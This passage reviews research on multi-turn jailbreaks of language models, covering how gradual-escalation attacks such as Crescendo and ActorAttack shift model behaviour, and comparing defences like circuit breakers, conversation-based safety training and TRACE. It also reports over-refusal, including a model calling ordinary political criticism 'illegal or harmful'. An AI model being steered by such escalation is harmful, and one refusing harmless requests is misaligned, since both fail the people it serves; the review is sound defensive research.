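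They began with five successful Crescendo conversations they had written by hand against a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and fed it to the model after only the last user message, then after the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. At each length, they recorded the model's internal activity on every token of that reply. A separate classifier, trained on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges, labelled each token harmful or benign. It was more than 99% accurate on single-turn exchanges outside its training data.

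As they restored more turns, the share of tokens that the classifier labelled harmful tended to fall. The largest drop came with the first added turn in four of the five conversations. When they replaced the history with a blunt request for the same content, the share rose in every case. The reply was identical throughout, so these changes came entirely from the text before it.

Two further experiments tested whether the history's effect depends on its content or on who wrote it. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The attack generally still worked, with nearly identical results. In the other, they kept the conversation's format but stopped the final reply from drawing on the earlier replies. The classifier then scored some final replies as clearly more harmful. The scores of others changed much less,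 and in those cases the attack's effect seems to have come mostly from the user's messages.

This is fairly strong evidence against the consistency story, at least for these models. The text of the earlier replies can affect the next one, but labelling them as the model's own makes little difference. Anil and colleagues found something similar with many-shot attacks, where swapping the user and assistant labels left the slope of the power law about the same. However, forcing attackers to use imitation labels did weaken many-shot attacks on Ackerman and Panickssery's unmodified Llama model. They suspect that such a small model has trouble recognising text with unfamiliar labels as a dialogue.

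The model's replies are still useful to an attacker because they supply relevant, fluent text that the attacker would otherwise have to write. The single-message version requires someone to have those replies already.

The same work helps explain why circuit breakers work poorly against Crescendo. If a conversation makes the model represent a harmful reply as benign, the disruption this defence relies on may never start. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten harmful goals, and 54.2% succeeded against the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the original. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks.

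The gap between 54.2% and 3.8% is too large to dismiss, but the comparison isn't controlled. The single-turn figure comes from another study that used other attacks, while each Crescendo attempt could take up to ten turns and back up as many as ten times after a refusal. The automated judges' verdicts also sometimes conflicted with the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers wrote the five conversations for close study by hand.

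The findings about representations come from only five conversations and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. All five attacks succeeded, so the findings don't show whether failed attacks would have produced the same shift. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier might be detecting some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness. Crescendo replies differ from the classifier's training examples in context length, topic and tone, and any of these differences could make the classifier rate them as more benign.

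### Amount of context or its order

A long conversation differs from a single message in how much text it contains and in how that text leads up to the final request. In *SoK*, a survey that includes experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. They tested the same 100 harmful requests in three ways: asking once, rewording the request slightly after each refusal, and using Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. Both multi-turn methods had a limit of ten turns. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4o.

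| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating a request barely helps, so extra turns and extra attempts explain little of the escalation's success here. This seems to conflict with Salmani and Lewis's finding that persistence alone made models less likely to refuse over long conversations, but their simulated user could change its approach and they tested different models.

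However, repeating the request is a poor control for conversation length, because each repeat follows a refusal. The context fills with refusals, which are a pattern for the model to continue. A fairer control would use the same number of turns, with the model answering each request and no escalation.

Li and colleagues ran something close to that in a second experiment, with 50 harmful requests and seven open models. Before each request, they asked a fixed number of related questions from a collection in which each question is labeled by how malicious it is. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed at a low level, or came from mixed levels in random order.

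| Model | Rising | Low throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that deliberately organising the questions matters more than accumulating context. That is right for Llama-3, where both alternatives did much worse than rising questions. But low-level questions did as well as rising ones on the two Vicuna models, and came within ten percentage points, or five requests out of 50, on Mistral, Qwen2 and ChatGLM. Escalation therefore added little on those five models.

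The effect of random order varies just as much between models. It ruined the attack on Vicuna, made no difference on Mistral and lowered its success on Gemma by only six points. One possible reason for the Vicuna result is that a malicious question near the start draws a refusal, which then stays in the context, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that reordering the history or inserting a refusal lowers compliance with an unchanged final request. If refusals in the context protect a model, then each refusal in the first experiment made the next repeated request less likely to succeed, and the gap between 18% and 71% on GPT-4o overstates how much escalation adds to a conversation of the same length.

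## Safety training that has seen too few conversations

The remaining explanation concerns the training data. A model that learns refusal from isolated harmful requests learns to react to messages that look harmful by themselves. This training never covers cases like the profanity experiment, where the final message looked innocent because "it" stood for the swear word.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument. Without some assumption about how single requests relate to conversations, a low training loss on single requests puts no limit on the harm over several turns. Two models can have exactly the same training loss even if one gives no unsafe replies in a ten-turn conversation and the other gives ten.

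People who favour this explanation often treat two claims as one: that safety data contain few conversations in which the model should refuse, and that this shortage is why multi-turn jailbreaks work. The first could be true without the second if refusals learned from single prompts generalised to conversations. A model trained on many conversations with refusals could also still comply with harmful requests.

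### What the training data contain

The leading laboratories mostly don't disclose what is in their safety data. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI used refusal training for o3 and a newer method, which focuses on whether the output is safe, for GPT-5 Thinking. It also compares the two methods on a smaller model, using the same amount of safety training for each. The paper shows how OpenAI judges replies during training, but not how many of those replies came late in a conversation. Anthropic's 2026 system cards report multi-turn test scores, but these don't show what the models were trained on.

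According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety examples make up 1.6% of the data in one of Beam's fine-tuning stages. That figure combines single requests and conversations. The developers rewrote and trained on only the last turn of each conversation. They built the data in rounds, each time adding prompts that had just worked against the current model.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 112 were for evaluation only, and just six consisted of good example interactions made specifically for training. Open training data for safety was therefore scarce in general, including data on conversations.

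The table gives the sizes of some datasets from *Defensive M2S* (2026), *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (2025) and *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026). It also includes sizes from the three training studies discussed next, *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Content | Size |
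|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Text, single questions | 333,000 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Text, conversations | about 32,000 |
| SafeMTData | Text, conversations | 1,680 |
| XGuard-Train | Text, conversations | about 30,000 |
| SPA-VL | Images and text, single questions | 100,788 |
| STEER-SFT | Images and text, conversations | 12,934 |
| MINT-Safe | Images and text, conversations | 11,270 |

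Conversations are a minority of public safety training data, but there are tens of thousands of them. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, two years before Crescendo, with a preferred and a rejected version of each conversation. Those conversations are short. A larger collection, mostly HH-RLHF, averages 3.23 turns. The shortage in 2024 was probably of conversations that build slowly through harmless-looking turns and end in a refusal. XGuard-Train and the newer image datasets have since made these much easier to get, though nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether those laboratories ever lacked them.

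### What changes when a model trains on conversations

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, on conversations of up to ten turns. They used other models to expand single questions about images into these conversations. One wrote the attacker's messages and another wrote good replies. They kept a conversation only if every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average.

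Reinforcement learning followed. A "tutor" model scored each of Qwen's replies and wrote the next attack in response to it. If $r_t$ is the score at turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns, the reward was

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first term lowers the reward for the whole conversation if any reply is bad, however good the others are. The table compares this method with earlier ones that train on single turns. Each score is a safety pass rate averaged over five test sets.

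| Training | 3B, one turn | 3B, several turns | 7B, one turn | 7B, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3 | 12.6 | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS (single-turn) | 73.2 | 26.9 | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SPA-VL (single-turn) | 73.5 | 23.8 | 77.1 | 37.3 |
| SaFeR-VLM (single-turn) | 72.0 | 32.4 | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 79.9 | 41.6 | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 81.8 | 55.6 | 87.9 | 64.9 |

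The fall from about 73 to 24–27, which Hu and colleagues describe as a collapse, is large, but part of it comes from a harder test, because every model's score falls, including those of the models trained on conversations. TIS and SPA-VL also roughly doubled the 3B model's original multi-turn score, so some of what a model learns from single requests carries over to conversations.

The scores also depend on the quality of the replies, not only on whether they are harmless. The judge rated each reply from −3 to 3, giving a bare refusal 0, a correct refusal with a lecture 2, and only an ideal reply 3. A single-turn reply had to score 3 to pass, while a conversation had to average at least 2.8. A conversation with four 3s and two 2s averages 2.67, so a conversation can fail without containing anything harmful.

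A more direct comparison comes from training the 3B model on either single turns or conversations. Fine-tuning on single turns gave a multi-turn score of 21.8, which fell to 17.1 after reinforcement learning. With conversations, the score was 41.6 after fine-tuning and 55.5 after reinforcement learning. This is the study's best evidence that training on conversations matters, though the amount of training may also have differed, because each conversation contains about six replies to learn from.

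The test conversations came from the same pipeline as the training ones and were written in advance, so the attacker couldn't adapt. Results on the independent SafeMT benchmark are somewhat reassuring. Full training reduced the success rate of attacks on the 3B model from 41.9% to 16.7% in four-turn conversations and from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn ones. Hu and colleagues didn't test a single-turn method on SafeMT, so the results don't show how much of the improvement required training on conversations.

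At 7B, the training method mattered at least as much as whether the training data were single turns or conversations. SaFeR-VLM, which trains on single turns, scored 55.2 in multi-turn tests, ahead of plain fine-tuning on conversations at 50.3.

### Whether the protection carries over to other attacks

If models need more conversations, a bigger dataset should protect against more attacks. Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData's 1,680 conversations with 14,000 from XGuard-Train. They generated XGuard-Train by running their X-Teaming attack on 10,000 harmful requests and replacing the harmful replies with refusals. The researchers who developed another attack, ActorAttack, created SafeMTData.

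They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instruction data, alone or mixed with one of these datasets, and ran both attacks on each version. Both attacks adapt their messages to the model's replies.

| Added safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 44.0% | 62.3% |
| SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 29.0% |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

Each dataset protects best against the attack its creators designed. XGuard-Train supplied about eight times as many conversations, yet ActorAttack succeeded twice as often against a model trained on it as against one trained on SafeMTData. The kind of conversation therefore seems to matter more than the number. Each dataset also gives Llama some protection against the other attack, but it gives Qwen-2.5-7B very little. SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen only from 79.2% to 77.4%, and XGuard-Train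 lowered ActorAttack's only from 21.4% to 18.2%.

The averages of 20.8% and 29.0% also understate the risk. With more attack plans, more retries and up to ten turns, X-Teaming succeeded 52.2% of the time against the XGuard-Train model and 93.7% against the SafeMTData model, which raises the averages to 35.6% and 51.3%. An attacker with more resources can undo much of the training's benefit.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

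A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Training on refusals alone pushes models towards refusing everything, even when the training data contains no multi-turn conversations. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding helpful replies to the training data restored some of the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Models trained on the best mixtures refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones.

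Lu and colleagues measured how much adding conversations to safety training increases refusals of harmless prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with circuit breakers, the defence that had carried over poorly from single requests to Crescendo, first using single-turn data and then adding harmful conversations based on SafeMTData. They also tested the result on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how a drug harms the body. In the table, the first three columns show attack success rates and the last three show the share of harmless prompts refused.

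| Training data | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Single requests | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Conversations added | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| Full X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 15.0% |

Training on single requests alone halved Crescendo's success rate and cut RedQueen's by about 70%, which we would not expect if these attacks worked because safety training included too few conversations. It did little against ActorAttack, where adding conversations from SafeMTData helped most. The same researchers made SafeMTData and ActorAttack, so the largest gain is again on the attack that the training data resemble.

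Adding conversations also raised refusals of harmless prompts by almost 30 percentage points on OR-Bench and PHTest. The full X-Boundary method avoids most of this increase by adding 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, each with a helpful answer, and by training the model to keep its internal representations of those exchanges apart from its representations of refusals.

The most useful comparison is between the version trained on single requests and full X-Boundary, because they refuse harmless prompts at similar rates. All three attacks succeed less often against X-Boundary, including the two that didn't supply its training conversations. So the conversations taught the model something beyond refusing more often. However, the tests of harmless requests all use single prompts, so a model could pass them and still break off an innocent conversation that reaches a sensitive subject.

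### Training with no conversations at all

Li, Li and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the idea that safety training fails because it includes too few conversations. Their method, TRACE, trains on 400 examples, each with one harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply, and none of them are multi-turn conversations. TRACE differs from ordinary preference training in how it distributes the training signal among tokens.

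For the safe reply, TRACE compares the original model with a copy whose weights lack the internal direction associated with refusing. The score of token $y_j$ is

$$r_j = \log P_{\text{original}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}) - \log P_{\text{copy}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

A high score marks a token that depends on the ability to refuse. TRACE then passes part of each token's score back to the tokens before it:

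$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the words "I", "cannot" and "help" had scores of 0.2, 2 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value TRACE uses, $G$ is about 1.3 for "I", 2.25 for "cannot" and 0.5 for "help". The word "I" counts for much more than its score alone would give it, because it leads to "cannot". Training gives extra weight to tokens with a high $G$.

In the rejected reply, TRACE selects up to ten positions where the harmful token has gained the most probability, or lost the least, compared with the original model. At each position, it trains against that token and the most likely alternatives to it. Another term penalises large gradients to limit other changes to the model.

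The link to conversations is an assumption. Let $Q(c)$ be the total probability that a model gives to unsafe next tokens in context $c$. Pair each context $c$ in a conversation with a training context $\bar{c}$ that has the same harmful aim. The assumption is that the two contexts differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the directions that matter:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar{c}), \qquad Q_{\text{old}}(\bar{c}) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{old}}(c)$$

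If training cuts the unsafe probability in the single-turn context by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, then combining the inequalities gives

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta} Q_{\text{old}}(c)$$

If training cuts it a hundredfold and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 3, the conversation gets at least an elevenfold reduction, but if $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 10, the result guarantees no reduction. The result covers only contexts that have a suitable partner in the training data.

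This assumption is close to the claim in dispute, since multi-turn jailbreaks work because earlier turns make a model treat the same aim differently. Nobody, including Li, Li and colleagues, has measured $\varepsilon$. Only experiments can show whether single-turn training is enough, because the mathematics gives only the conditions under which it would be.

They ran seven multi-turn attacks on five models and compared TRACE with seven other methods that used the same 400 examples. The table gives the average success rate over the seven attacks.

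| Model | Original | Best other method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unclear | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

TRACE averages 29.0% across the five models, and the best alternatives average 51.9%. This is a harder test of generalisation than most of those above, because none of the attacks resembles the training data in form and five of the seven adapt to the model's replies.

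The reported success rates for the original Qwen-3.5-27B and the original Llama-3.1-8B match to two decimal places on all seven attacks, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong. One rival method's figures for Qwen-3.6-27B also match its Llama figures on six of the seven attacks. Li, Li and colleagues chose TRACE's settings on Llama using the same benchmarks they report, and changing one setting, $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average from 27.1% to 40.3%. The other models used similar settings and still improved, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

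TRACE also makes the model more cautious. Llama refused 5.5% of XSTest's safe prompts before training and 17.2% afterwards. In one published example, it discussed common criticisms of political leaders, then refused to say which ones people most often make of the current president, calling such criticism "illegal or harmful". With a weaker gradient penalty, refusals fell to 12.2% and the average attack success rate rose to 31.3%. A rival method with almost the same refusal rate (11.8%) had an attack success rate of 59.3%, so extra caution accounts for little of TRACE's advantage.

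A method using only 400 single requests halved multi-turn attack success, so a lack of conversations does not seem to be the whole problem. This makes it hard to maintain the strong claim that a model must see conversations to become safer in them. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE's results look similar to those from training on conversations. Average attack success across X-Teaming and ActorAttack is 28.1% with TRACE, 20.8% with XGuard-Train and 29.0% with SafeMTData, though the studies used different attacking models, judges and budgets.

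It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that conversations are one useful source of training signal and that ordinary methods get too little from single requests. Five of the seven rival methods made Llama more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, even though all seven used the same data as TRACE. TRACE also fails often against X-Teaming, the most persistent attacker, which succeeds 54.0% of the time on average and 76.7% on Qwen-3.5-9B. Training on conversations might prevent some of these failures, but none of the rival methods trained on any. Even X-Boundary, which normally uses conversations, had only the 400 single requests.
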